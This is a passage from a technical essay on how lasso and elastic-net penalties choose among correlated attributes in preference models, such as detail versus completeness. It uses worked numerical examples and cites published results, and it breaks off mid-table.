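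The fit is therefore almost as good at one end of the edge as at the other, and a small advantage can push the solution to a corner. On the diamond for λ = 0.15, the absolute weights add up to 0.15. The average squared error is 0.9325 with all the weight on detail, 0.9344 with an equal split and 0.9385 with all the weight on completeness. On the line through this edge, the error is lowest where the weight on detail is 0.20 larger than the weight on completeness. Because the two weights total only 0.15, that point lies beyond the corner where all the weight is on detail, so that corner is the solution.

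### What is left for the other attribute to explain

The path of solutions as λ falls also explains why a weak but unrelated attribute can enter ahead of a strong near-duplicate. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) introduced an algorithm that adds variables one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the model hasn't yet explained. A small modification of the algorithm produces the whole lasso path.

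In the example, detail enters first. As its weight grows, it explains the choices that completeness would also have explained. Every time λ falls by 0.01, the leftover correlation of completeness falls by 0.009, so the gap between it and the threshold shrinks by only 0.001. The gap starts at 0.02, so completeness doesn't reach the threshold until λ has fallen by 0.20.

A third attribute, politeness, has a correlation of 0.12 with the choice and zero with the other two attributes. Because politeness is uncorrelated with detail, its correlation with what detail leaves unexplained is still 0.12, so it enters at λ = 0.12, ahead of completeness. At λ = 0.11, the model keeps detail and politeness but not completeness, even though completeness alone predicts choices far better than politeness alone.

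This order makes sense for prediction. In an unpenalized squared-error fit, detail explains 9.00% of the variation in choices, and adding completeness raises that to only 9.05%. Adding politeness instead raises it to 10.44%, so detail and politeness are the better pair for an analyst who wants a short list that predicts well. But the list can mislead someone who reads it as a record of what people value. Completeness is missing because it is redundant, and the list doesn't show whether a missing attribute is redundant or irrelevant.

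### A theorem about two stand-ins

Statisticians had described this behaviour for years before anyone proved a precise version of it. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof. They consider an outcome generated by

$$y=\beta_Z Z+X_3+\varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ and $X_3$ are independent signals with variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The analyst observes $X_3$ directly but can't observe $Z$, and has only two noisy measurements of it:

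$$X_1=Z+\zeta_1,\qquad X_2=Z+\zeta_2.$$

In a preference model, $Z$ might be the thoroughness that people respond to, $X_1$ and $X_2$ might be the scores for detail and completeness, and $X_3$ might be politeness. Detail and completeness are then equally good stand-ins for thoroughness. The weight $\beta_Z$ is greater than 1, so thoroughness matters more than politeness.

Theorem 1 concerns the order in which attributes enter as λ falls. Under its conditions, the probability that $X_1$ enters first and $X_3$ second is at least

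$$\frac12-C\left(\beta_Z^2+1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\right)^{7/2}\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{n^{1/4}},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of observations and $C$ is a fixed constant. By symmetry, the same bound applies to $X_2$ entering first and $X_3$ second. As $n$ grows, each probability approaches one half, so the fit almost certainly takes one stand-in, then the weaker signal, and leaves the other stand-in for later. For any λ between the second entry and the next change in the kept set, the model contains politeness and either detail or completeness, as if a coin toss had decided which. (Across repeated subsamples, this coin toss becomes the vote splitting that weakens stability selection.)

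The conditions are narrow. All the variables are Gaussian, and the model is a linear regression, not a Bradley–Terry fit to whole-number scores. The errors in the two stand-ins must have variance

$$\sigma_\zeta^2=\frac{10}{\sqrt{n\log n}},$$

so the stand-ins become more alike as the dataset grows. With a million observations, their correlation is about 0.997. The weight $\beta_Z$ must lie in an interval just above 1, whose two ends both approach 1 as $n$ increases.

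That last condition comes from the proof, which requires the weaker signal, $X_3$, to enter after one stand-in and before the other. The two stand-ins are equally good in the population, so only sampling noise separates their entries, and the gap shrinks as $n$ grows. $X_3$ reliably enters in that gap only if it is nearly as strong as $Z$. If $\beta_Z$ is much larger, both stand-ins can enter before $X_3$. Faletto and Bien point out that this could even be better for prediction, because two noisy measurements of an important signal are more informative than one.

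The theorem's conditions also require a large sample: more than 44,000 observations, even with almost no noise in the outcome. At that size the bound is above zero only if $C$ is below about 0.02, and the theorem doesn't give a value for $C$. The theorem therefore shows that the behaviour occurs in the limit, but it doesn't predict what will happen in a dataset of 1,000 preference pairs. The entry condition is more useful for that, because one can apply it directly to the correlations in the data.

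### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

The lasso's choice among correlated variables is literally random only when they are exact duplicates. With near-duplicates, refitting the same data at the same λ keeps the same variables every time, whichever correct algorithm one uses. People who write about the lasso nevertheless often describe its choice among correlated variables in general as random. The scikit-learn documentation warns that the lasso is likely to pick one "at random", *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* says that it will "arbitrarily choose one and ignore the others", and Zou and Hastie write that it "does not care which one is selected".

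What makes the choice arbitrary is that the data determine it through differences that are mostly noise. In the example, everything depends on whether detail or completeness has the higher correlation with the choice. The standard error of the difference between those two correlations is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

which is 0.02 for 500 pairs and ρ = 0.9. The observed difference is also 0.02. A difference of one standard error is weak evidence about which attribute is ahead, but the L1 fit at λ = 0.15 gives detail all the weight anyway.

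One might expect the problem to disappear as attributes become more alike, since the difference between their correlations with the choice must then shrink. It does shrink, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, while the entry condition divides it by $1-\rho$. If detail and completeness were equally good in the population, sampling noise alone would typically separate their entry points by about

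$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}}.$$

For 500 pairs, this delay is 0.20 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.28 at ρ = 0.95, so the penalty treats more similar attributes more unequally. If the delay exceeds the leading attribute's correlation with the choice, the other attribute never enters with a positive weight. Zou and Hastie make the related point that the difference between two predictors' lasso weights need not approach zero as their correlation approaches 1.

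An equal pair also has no true order of entry to estimate from the data. *New explanations and inference for least angle regression* (Gregory and Nordman, 2026) treats the order in which variables enter as a noisy estimate of the order that the noiseless average outcome would give. The theory covers only cases where variables would enter one at a time without noise, because the original algorithm can give unclear output when there are ties.

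Sampling noise can also favour an attribute that people don't care about. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) describes this as a known problem, in which the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones it is correlated with. Suppose completeness alone drives the choices and has a true correlation of 0.30 with them. Detail, which has a correlation of 0.9 with completeness, then has a true correlation of 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 with the choices. With 500 pairs, detail would still have the higher sample correlation in about 7% of samples, and at moderate values of λ the model would then keep detail and drop completeness.

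More pairs reduce this risk but don't remove errors in the judge's scores. Suppose detail and completeness matter equally to people, and each would correlate at 0.303 with the choice if the judge scored it perfectly. If random scoring error makes up 2% of the variance in the detail differences and 15% in the completeness differences, the observed correlations are about 0.30 and 0.28. Detail would then enter first, even with a million pairs, because the judge scores it more consistently.

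## How the kept set changes with the sample and the penalty strength

The set of attributes an L1 fit keeps depends on which preference pairs the developer happened to collect and on the value of λ. We can estimate how much each matters from the entry condition in the previous section. Collecting more pairs fixes some of the resulting errors, but not those caused by the penalty itself.

### A new sample of pairs

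Suppose detail and completeness each have a true correlation of 0.30 with the choice, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Neither is the better predictor, but in any actual sample one of them will have a slightly higher correlation with the choice. Call the higher correlation $c_1$ and the lower one $c_2$. Rearranging the entry condition shows that the fit keeps exactly one attribute when

$$c_1-c_2>(1-\rho)(c_1-\lambda).$$

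With 500 pairs, the standard error of the gap is √(0.2/500) = 0.02. At λ = 0.25, and with $c_1$ at about 0.30, a gap of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 is enough to exclude the second attribute. That is a quarter of a standard error, and a normal variable differs from its mean by more than that about 80% of the time. At λ = 0.15, the gap must exceed 0.015, or three quarters of a standard error, which happens in about 45% of samples.

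| Pairs | λ | Gap needed | In standard errors | Keeps exactly one | Two samples keep opposite attributes | Two samples keep the same set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 80% | 32% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 45% | 10% | 40% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.79 | 43% | 9% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 2.37 | 2% | under 0.1% | 96% |

The last two columns compare independent samples. When the fit keeps only one attribute, either is equally likely, so the chance that two samples keep opposite attributes is half the square of the probability in the previous column. Two teams that each collected 500 pairs and used λ = 0.25 would reach opposite conclusions about a third of the time, one reporting that people want detail and the other that they want completeness. Lowering λ to 0.15 makes opposite conclusions much rarer, but the two kept sets still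 match only 40% of the time, because often one team keeps both attributes and the other keeps one.

(These figures hold $c_1$ at 0.30. In reality the two correlations also rise and fall together, by about 0.04 with 500 pairs. Allowing for this lowers the 80% to about 70%, mostly because some samples then keep neither attribute. The other figures in that column barely change.)

One can also solve for the number of pairs. For the fit to keep only one of two equally good attributes in at most 5% of samples, it needs roughly

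$$n\approx\frac{7.7}{(1-\rho)(c-\lambda)^2},$$

where $c$ is their shared correlation with the choice. In the example this is about 3,400 pairs at λ = 0.15 and 31,000 at λ = 0.25. Raising the correlation between the attributes from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both numbers.

All of this assumes that the attributes are exactly tied. If the true correlation with the choice is 0.30 for detail and 0.28 for completeness, then at λ = 0.15 a fit to 500 pairs keeps detail alone about 60% of the time, completeness alone 4% of the time, and both 36% of the time. With 5,000 pairs, it keeps detail alone about 79% of the time, and with enough pairs that share would approach 100%. The kept set becomes more stable as the sample grows, but it leaves out completeness, which doesn't enter until λ falls to 0.10.

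### A stand-in that more pairs cannot remove

In that example, the fit at least keeps an attribute that is a good predictor on its own. In a worse case, the L1 penalty can keep an attribute that doesn't affect choices and drop the ones that do.

Suppose correctness and detail are uncorrelated, and each has a true weight of 0.3. A third attribute, thoroughness, has a correlation of 0.67 with each of them, because the judge tends to call a response thorough when it is correct or detailed. Thoroughness has a true weight of zero, so it predicts preference only through these correlations.

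Correctness and detail each have a correlation of 0.30 with the choice. Thoroughness picks up part of both effects, so its correlation with the choice is

$$0.67\times0.3+0.67\times0.3=0.402,$$

which is higher than either. Thoroughness therefore enters first, at λ = 0.402, and its weight is then 0.402 − λ. The leftover correlation of correctness, and by symmetry of detail, is

$$0.3-0.67\,(0.402-\lambda).$$

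The two real attributes enter when this reaches λ, at λ = 0.031/0.33, or about 0.093. For λ between 0.40 and 0.09, the kept set contains only thoroughness.

Below 0.093 the model contains all three attributes, and each must have a leftover correlation of exactly λ. Let $a$ be the weight on each of the real attributes and $b$ the weight on thoroughness. Then

$$0.3-a-0.67\,b=\lambda,\qquad 0.402-1.34\,a-b=\lambda.$$

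Solving these gives $b\approx3.33\lambda$ and $a\approx0.3-3.23\lambda$. The weight on thoroughness is positive for every λ above zero, so no penalty strength gives the right answer.

| λ | Correctness | Detail | Thoroughness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.302 |
| 0.05 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.166 |
| 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

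These are the true correlations, with no sampling noise, so the table describes what the fit converges to as the number of pairs grows. (The example uses squared error, as before.)

### The irrepresentable condition

In this example, the lasso wrongly keeps thoroughness because it shrinks the weights on correctness and detail. Suppose a fit kept only correctness and detail. The penalty would shrink both weights from 0.3 to 0.3 − λ, leaving each attribute with a leftover correlation of λ. Thoroughness would then have a leftover correlation of 0.67λ + 0.67λ = 1.34λ. A dropped attribute can have a leftover correlation of at most λ, so the solution must include thoroughness. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) give the same explanation for the general problem, that the lasso shrinks the real weights too heavily and picks up correlated irrelevant variables to compensate.

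Their irrepresentable condition is a test for this. Let $S$ be the set of attributes with nonzero true weights, $\Sigma_{SS}$ the matrix of correlations among them, and $\Sigma_{jS}$ the row of correlations between an irrelevant attribute $j$ and the attributes in $S$. The condition is that, for every irrelevant attribute,

$$\left|\Sigma_{jS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_S)\right|<1.$$

The product $\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the weights from a regression that predicts attribute $j$ from the real attributes. For thoroughness, these weights add up to 1.34 after flipping the sign of the weight on any attribute that people dislike, which is above the limit of 1.

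For linear regression with a fixed number of attributes, Zhao and Yu prove that if every value stays below 1 by some margin, the probability that the lasso recovers the right set with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow. They also prove that this probability does not approach 1 if any value is above 1, even when the analyst can choose the best λ separately for each dataset.

In the thoroughness example, we can calculate how often the L1 penalty keeps the right two attributes. Sampling noise sometimes lowers thoroughness's leftover correlation enough to cancel the excess 0.34λ, and then some λ gives the right result. The noise has the required sign in half of samples, so an analyst who somehow knew the best λ for each sample would keep the right attributes about half the time, whether the sample had 500 pairs or 5 million. With a single λ fixed in advance, the best possible rate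 is about 36%.

The result that guarantees recovery also requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of pairs $n$ grows, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The prediction-error rates of Yao and colleagues use λ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A λ chosen this way for prediction is therefore too small to guarantee correct selection, even when the irrepresentable condition holds.

The signs of the weights can matter as much as the correlations. Zhao and Yu ran nearly the same example with 1,000 observations, correlations of 2/3, and true weights of 2 and 3. The lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When they changed the weights to −2 and 3, the two contributions cancelled, so the condition held and the lasso could exclude the irrelevant variable. The equivalent for preferences would be people who like correctness but dislike detail. People like most named attributes,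 and these are mostly positively correlated, so I expect the contributions to add up more often than they cancel.

With only one real attribute, the condition always holds unless a stand-in is a perfect copy. If completeness alone drives choices and detail has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the value is 0.9, and detail will drop out of the model given enough pairs. The condition can fail once there are two real attributes, and the more there are, the weaker the correlations that can make it fail. With $k$ uncorrelated real attributes that people like, a stand-in violates the condition as soon as its correlation with each exceeds $1/k$. An earlier section described a thoroughness score that was nearly the sum of five attributes and had a correlation of only 0.44 with each. If people cared about all five and not about thoroughness itself, the value would be 2.18.

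Nobody can check directly whether the condition holds, because it depends on which attributes actually matter. Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices to get a rough sense of how often it holds. With 32 variables, the condition held for 83% of matrices when 4 variables were relevant, 22% when 8 were and 1.3% when 16 were. Random matrices don't look much like the correlations among detail, depth and completeness, so these numbers aren't estimates for preference data. But they suggest that an L1 fit on about 30 named attributes has a reasonable chance of recovering the right set only if very few of them matter.

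Other methods can select the right attributes under much weaker conditions. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends either dropping attributes with small fitted weights and then refitting, or using the adaptive lasso, which penalizes attributes with large initial weights less heavily. In the table above, a cutoff of 0.1 at λ = 0.01 would remove thoroughness and keep the right pair. But this needs a lot of data. With 500 pairs, the unpenalized weight on thoroughness has a standard error of about 0.13, so it would often be above the cutoff by chance.

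### Why cross-validation does not settle the set

Most analysts would let cross-validation choose λ, which works well for prediction. *Risk-consistency of cross-validation with lasso-type procedures* (2013) proves that, given enough data, a lasso with a cross-validated λ predicts about as well as the best linear predictor of comparable size.

The λ that predicts best is usually too small to select attributes well. A small λ keeps some irrelevant attributes, but their weights are small, so they reduce accuracy less than a large λ does by shrinking the useful weights. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) concludes that the lasso is better as a filter, since the kept set will probably contain the real variables plus some noise, which a second step should separate. *Stable variable selection for right censored data* (2012) describes an experiment in which Meinshausen and Bühlmann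 randomly shuffled all but 6 of 4,088 gene measurements, so that the shuffled ones were pure noise. With a cross-validated λ, the lasso kept 14 of the shuffled measurements.

Prediction error also changes slowly with λ, so quite different kept sets can predict almost equally well. In the thoroughness example, the average squared error is 0.820 at λ = 0, 0.828 at 0.05 and 0.848 at 0.10. The kept set contains all three attributes at 0.05 but only thoroughness at 0.10. With 500 pairs, a cross-validated error has a standard error of about 0.028, which is as large as the difference in error between λ = 0 and λ = 0.10.

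The kept set can therefore depend on the rule used to choose λ. The minimum-error rule takes the λ with the lowest cross-validated error. The one-standard-error rule takes the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum, on the grounds that a simpler model with about the same accuracy is preferable. In the example with 500 pairs, the first rule would choose a λ close to zero and usually keep all three attributes. The second would choose a λ of about 0.10, just inside the range where the fit keeps only thoroughness. Neither rule would usually keep only correctness and detail. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error is smaller, and both rules would usually keep all three attributes.

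Even with a fixed rule and fixed data, the random division into folds can change which attributes the lasso keeps. In *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2023) used data on 390 candidates for parliament in Sierra Leone, with 48 characteristics each. They ran tenfold cross-validation many times, changing only the division into folds. The two most common results, a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, each occurred more than 20% of the time. The researchers who collected the data had guarded against this by repeating the division 400 times and keeping the characteristics that the lasso selected more than 200 times.

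That procedure removes the randomness of the folds but not of the sample, because every repetition uses the same observations. Even if the code is reproducible, fitting the preference model to next month's votes can give a different list of attributes.

### A measure of agreement between kept sets

One can measure how much the kept set varies by refitting the model on many resamples of the pairs and comparing the sets it keeps. The share of attributes that two sets have in common is an imperfect measure of stability, because it rises with the size of the sets even when the selection is random. For example, any two sets of 8 attributes out of 10 must share at least 6.

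Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 existing measures, found that each lacked at least one property they considered essential, and proposed a new one that corrects for chance. Let $M$ be the number of refits, $d$ the number of attributes, $\hat p_j$ the share of refits that keep attribute $j$, and $\bar k$ the average size of the kept set. Then

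$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance of the keep-or-drop decision, and the denominator is what that average would be if each refit chose its attributes at random. The measure is 1 when every refit keeps the same set and about 0 when the selection is no more consistent than random choice. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a conventional scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

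A high stability value can hide an even split between two attributes. Suppose there are 10 attributes, and every refit keeps the same three, drops the same five, and keeps either detail or completeness with equal probability. The average size is 4, the numerator is (0.25 + 0.25)/10 = 0.05, and the denominator is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The stability is about 0.79, which counts as "excellent", even though the refits are evenly split on whether people care about detail or completeness. The proportion of refits that keep each attribute would show this split, so it is worth checking along with the overall value.

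Nogueira and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose λ for stability as well as prediction. They fitted L1-penalized logistic regressions to synthetic data with 100 features, 50 of them relevant and correlated with each other. When the correlation was 0.3, the final model with the λ that predicted best included 14 irrelevant features. A larger λ removed all 14 with very little loss of accuracy, but the model then missed 20 relevant features rather than 19.

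With a correlation of 0.8, choosing λ for both purposes again removed all 12 irrelevant features, but the final model contained only 11 of the 50 relevant ones. This approach therefore seems much more useful for avoiding false inclusions than for finding all the relevant features.

*A Stable Lasso* applies a rule of this kind, choosing the smallest λ with a stability of at least 0.75 or, if no λ reaches that, the smallest λ whose stability is within one standard deviation of the highest observed. On data from 60 mice with 22,575 gene measurements each, the ordinary lasso's stability never exceeded 0.054. This is an extreme case, with far more variables than a list of named attributes would have.

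The same paper points out that selection can be made more stable without becoming more accurate. Penalizing some variables less than others, in the same way on every resample, breaks near-ties consistently, but poorly chosen penalty weights can lead the lasso to keep irrelevant variables every time. A slightly lower penalty for attributes that come earlier in the alphabet would probably make the choice between completeness and detail more stable. In the thoroughness example, a fit with plenty of pairs and λ = 0.2 would keep thoroughness alone in essentially every resample. Stability is therefore only weak evidence that a kept set is right, even though instability is a good reason to distrust one.

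### Reproducible weights in a large preference dataset

*JudgeProfile* has some of the best large-scale data on how reproducible attribute weights are, although it uses a ridge penalty rather than L1. It covers 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Language-model judges compared the responses in each pair on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and with the responses shown in both orders, and separately chose the better response. For each of 19 judges, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the judge's choices from its own attribute comparisons.

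They checked the weights by fitting the model separately to two halves of the pairs and correlating the two sets of 87 weights. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across judges, so the pooled weights are very reproducible by this measure. The headline figures, 0.91 to 0.99, are higher because they include a standard correction that estimates the correlation with twice as many pairs in each half.

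The weights from the two halves agree much less within single datasets. The researchers repeated the split-half exercise for each of the 17 sources and got figures from 0.19 to 0.78, with a median of 0.49. They treat these figures as a ceiling on how similar two judges' weights could appear. The lowest was for IF-RewardBench, which has 807 pairs, so each half had only about 400 pairs for estimating 87 weights. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, since MT-Bench and WebGPT each contributed 4,000 pairs but had figures of 0.78 and 0.38. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so very similar pairs may have ended up in both halves, which would raise its figure.

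The pooled correlations don't show that an L1 fit to the same data would have a stable kept set, because a few large weights can produce a high correlation on their own. Relative to a judge's average weight, the weight on harmfulness was about 5.4 in absolute size, while those on detail level, elaboration, explanatory depth and depth were between 0.3 and 0.7. The order of those four could differ between the two halves with almost no effect on the correlation, but the difference could change which of them an L1 fit keeps.

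A simulation in the same paper is consistent with this. The researchers gave all 19 judges identical true weights, then re-estimated the weights from simulated choices. The estimates correlated at 0.94 on average between judges, but the attribute rankings correlated at only 0.85.

Ridge weights also change gradually when the data change, whereas L1 weights can drop to zero, as they did for detail and completeness in the previous section. Models fitted to two halves of a dataset could therefore have similar ridge weights but different L1 kept sets.

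The pooled result suggests that an L1 penalty would probably keep attributes with large and distinctive weights, such as harmfulness and the correctness of the final answer, in most resamples. The results for single datasets are more discouraging. If a few thousand pairs aren't enough to estimate 87 ridge weights reliably, I wouldn't trust an L1 fit to choose correctly among near-synonyms with the same data. A heavily penalized fit might still reliably keep only three or four dominant attributes, but someone would have to run the L1 fits to find out.

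Human choices could well be harder to model than the language model's choices in *JudgeProfile*. There, the same model made both the attribute comparisons and the choices, so any feature of a response that affected one could also affect the other. A dataset of human votes has no such link, and it combines votes from people who want different things.

The paper's accuracy results also show that predicting preferences well does little to narrow down which attributes to keep. For four judges, the researchers fitted weights to each dataset's own preference labels, kept only the six attributes with the largest weights, and refitted. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower than with all 87 attributes. These six predict the labels almost as well as the full set, but they may not be the reasons for the labels. A different six, such as a set with depth in place of detail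 level, might predict them just as well.

Splitting a dataset randomly in half tests only for sampling noise, because both halves contain the same mix of sources. A different mix can also change the result. Choosing the more verbose response agrees with the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, one of the 17 datasets, and 27% of the time in another, PPE Best-of-K. A pooled fit gives verbosity a single weight, which could be highly reproducible across the halves and still have the wrong sign for one of these two datasets.

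## The elastic net: keeping correlated attributes together

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the L1 penalty, so that strongly correlated attributes get nearly the same weight. Zou and Hastie designed it with gene data in mind. They wanted a method that would drop irrelevant genes but keep all the genes in a group that work together, whereas the lasso tends to keep only one.

### Two penalties at once

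With κ for the ridge strength, and squared error as before, the elastic net minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

(This is Zou and Hastie's objective divided by two. Their L1 setting is 2λ and their ridge setting is κ.)

The L1 term still sets the weights of weak attributes to zero. The ridge term splits weight equally between exact duplicates, so the solution is always unique.

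Zou and Hastie also show that the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso on a larger dataset. The larger dataset adds one artificial preference pair for each attribute, in which the responses differ only on that attribute and the outcome is 0, halfway between the two possible choices. Because no two attributes differ together in the artificial pairs, the correlation between attributes in the combined data falls from ρ to ρ/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, the correlation between detail and completeness falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Unlike real pairs that differ on only one attribute, the artificial pairs add no information about which attribute people respond to.

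### Why correlated weights converge

In a lasso fit, every kept attribute has a leftover correlation of exactly λ, whether its weight is large or small. With the ridge term, the leftover correlation of an attribute with a positive weight must equal λ + κw, so

$$w_j=\frac{\text{leftover correlation of }j-\lambda}{\kappa}.$$

Two nearly identical attributes have nearly the same correlation with anything, including the part of the choice that the model hasn't explained. Their weights must then be nearly equal too. Zou and Hastie turn this into a bound. When outcomes are coded as +1 and −1, it is

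$$|\hat w_1-\hat w_2|\le\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\kappa},$$

which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. They state it for two nonzero weights with the same sign, but the same argument works if one weight is zero or the signs differ.

The bound is loose. For ρ = 0.9 and κ = 1 it allows a difference of 0.45, which is larger than any weight in the detail-and-completeness example. The exact difference is easy to find for two attributes. If both have positive weights, then

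$$c_1-w_1-\rho w_2=\lambda+\kappa w_1,\qquad c_2-\rho w_1-w_2=\lambda+\kappa w_2,$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho+\kappa}.$$

Detail and completeness have correlations of 0.30 and 0.28 with the choice. At λ = 0.15 and κ = 1, the elastic net gives them weights of about 0.057 and 0.039, which differ by 0.02/1.1, or about 0.018. The lasso at the same λ gives them weights of 0.15 and 0.

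(For a Bradley–Terry fit with small weights, the corresponding settings are about half the λ and a quarter of the κ, so κ = 1 here is like 0.25 there.)

### How the ridge term damps noise

With 500 pairs, the gap between the two correlations has a standard error of 0.02. An unpenalized fit divides the gap by 1 − ρ = 0.1, so the difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.20. The elastic net with κ = 1 divides the gap by 1.1, which lowers that standard error to about 0.018. If a new sample reversed the two correlations, the elastic net would swap the weights, 0.057 and 0.039, rather than replace one attribute with the other.

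The elastic net also makes the set of kept attributes more stable. The second attribute enters under the same condition as in the lasso, except that ρ/(1 + κ) replaces ρ, so completeness enters at λ = 0.264 instead of 0.10. Suppose the two attributes are equally good predictors, with a true correlation of 0.30 each. At λ = 0.15, the lasso keeps exactly one of them in about 45% of samples of 500 pairs, and the elastic net does so in well under 1%. At λ = 0.25, the figures are about 70% and 17%, allowing for samples in which the fit keeps neither.

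The elastic net's larger divisor shrinks real differences by the same factor as noise, so a gap of 1.5 standard errors between the correlations is still 1.5 standard errors between the weights. The elastic net therefore gives no better evidence than the lasso about which attribute matters more. Its advantage is that it doesn't turn weak evidence into an all-or-nothing choice between the attributes.

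### Double shrinkage

The elastic net shrinks each weight twice. An attribute that is uncorrelated with the others and has a correlation of 0.30 with the choice gets a weight of 0.15 under the lasso at λ = 0.15. The ridge term with κ = 1 then halves this to 0.075. Zou and Hastie call this the naive elastic net. They found that it predicted poorly unless it was very close to ridge or the lasso, and they argue that the second shrinkage adds bias without reducing variance much.

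Their correction multiplies every weight by 1 + κ, which leaves the kept set unchanged. The table shows both versions at λ = 0.15.

| Ridge strength κ | Completeness enters at λ | Detail, naive | Completeness, naive | Detail, corrected | Completeness, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (lasso) | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.132 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
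| 1 | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.140 | 0.119 |

As κ grows, the corrected weights approach 0.15 and 0.13, the weights the attributes would get if each were fitted alone. At that extreme the method ignores correlation, so two attributes that measure nearly the same thing each get full credit for it. The corrected weights are reasonable for comparing detail with completeness, but their total (0.28, against 0.15 under the lasso) could exaggerate how much the pair matters relative to politeness.

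### Credit for attributes that have no effect

The elastic net's main weakness as an explanation is that it gives weight to attributes just because they correlate with something that matters. In the earlier case where completeness alone drives the choices, detail is only a stand-in for completeness, but its true correlation with the choices is 0.27, against 0.30 for completeness. At λ = 0.15 and κ = 1, the elastic net gives completeness a weight of 0.060 and detail 0.033, so an attribute that people don't care about gets about 35% of the total weight. Adding more pairs at the same settings doesn't change this, because these weights are already computed from the true correlations. The lasso does better here because it drops detail given enough pairs.

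These weights are also hard to tell apart from the 0.057 and 0.039 in the earlier example, where an unpenalized fit gives both attributes positive weights. With 500 pairs, sampling noise alone could easily produce either result.

In the thoroughness example from the previous section, people care about correctness and detail, and thoroughness is a stand-in for both. At λ = 0.15 the lasso keeps only thoroughness. The elastic net with κ = 1 improves on this by keeping all three, but it gives thoroughness a weight of 0.098 and correctness and detail 0.042 each. Someone reading these weights would still conclude that thoroughness matters most.

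*When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (Wiecha, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about studies of pollutants, where the elastic net groups chemicals by patterns of exposure, not by their associations with health.

The problem is worse when correlated attributes have opposite effects. Wang, Nan and colleagues (2011), in *Random Lasso*, give the example of eggs, which are rich in both protein and cholesterol. One of their simulations had two groups of three variables, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and true weights of 3, 3 and −2. With 100 observations, the elastic net gave the two variables with negative true weights average weights of +0.54 and +0.61, and it never gave either one a negative weight in 100 runs. Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 observations barely helped. Their method, which averages lasso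 fits over resampled data and random subsets of the variables, got these two signs right in 81 and 83 of the 100 runs.

Detail and length could be a case like this in preference data. If people like detail but dislike the length that comes with it, an elastic net might assign positive coefficients to both.

### A second setting and a longer list

With the elastic net, analysts have to choose two settings instead of one, which software often expresses as an overall strength and a mixing parameter α. *Statistical predictions with glmnet* describes a widely used R package in which α = 1 gives the lasso and α = 0 gives ridge. Zou and Hastie define α the other way round, so the meaning of a given α depends on the paper. An equal mixture doesn't necessarily produce equal weights. For example, with λ = κ = 0.15, detail gets a weight of 0.108 and completeness gets 0.028 before any correction.

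The mixture can change which attributes an analyst reports, even when the length of the list is fixed. Politeness, which is uncorrelated with the other attributes, enters at λ = 0.12 whatever the value of κ. Under the lasso, a list of two contains detail and politeness. When κ is above about 0.013, completeness enters before politeness, and the list contains detail and completeness instead.

Zou and Hastie recommend cross-validating over a grid of ridge strengths as well as the L1 setting. This has the same limitation as cross-validating λ, because it chooses the mixture for prediction. In their prostate cancer data, the lasso and the elastic net each kept five of eight clinical measures but shared only four. Cross-validation chose a ridge strength of 1,000, which is so large that the elastic net effectively ignored the correlations between measures. The elastic net's test error was about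 24% lower than the lasso's, although the test set had only 30 patients.

The elastic net usually keeps more attributes than the lasso. *Structural randomised selection* (Wang, Richardson and Hill, 2022) compares the two on simulated data, using an equal mixture of L1 and L2 penalties for the elastic net and choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation. The table gives average results for samples of 100.

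| Simulated data | Relevant variables found (lasso) | Relevant variables found (elastic net) | Irrelevant variables kept (lasso) | Irrelevant variables kept (elastic net) |
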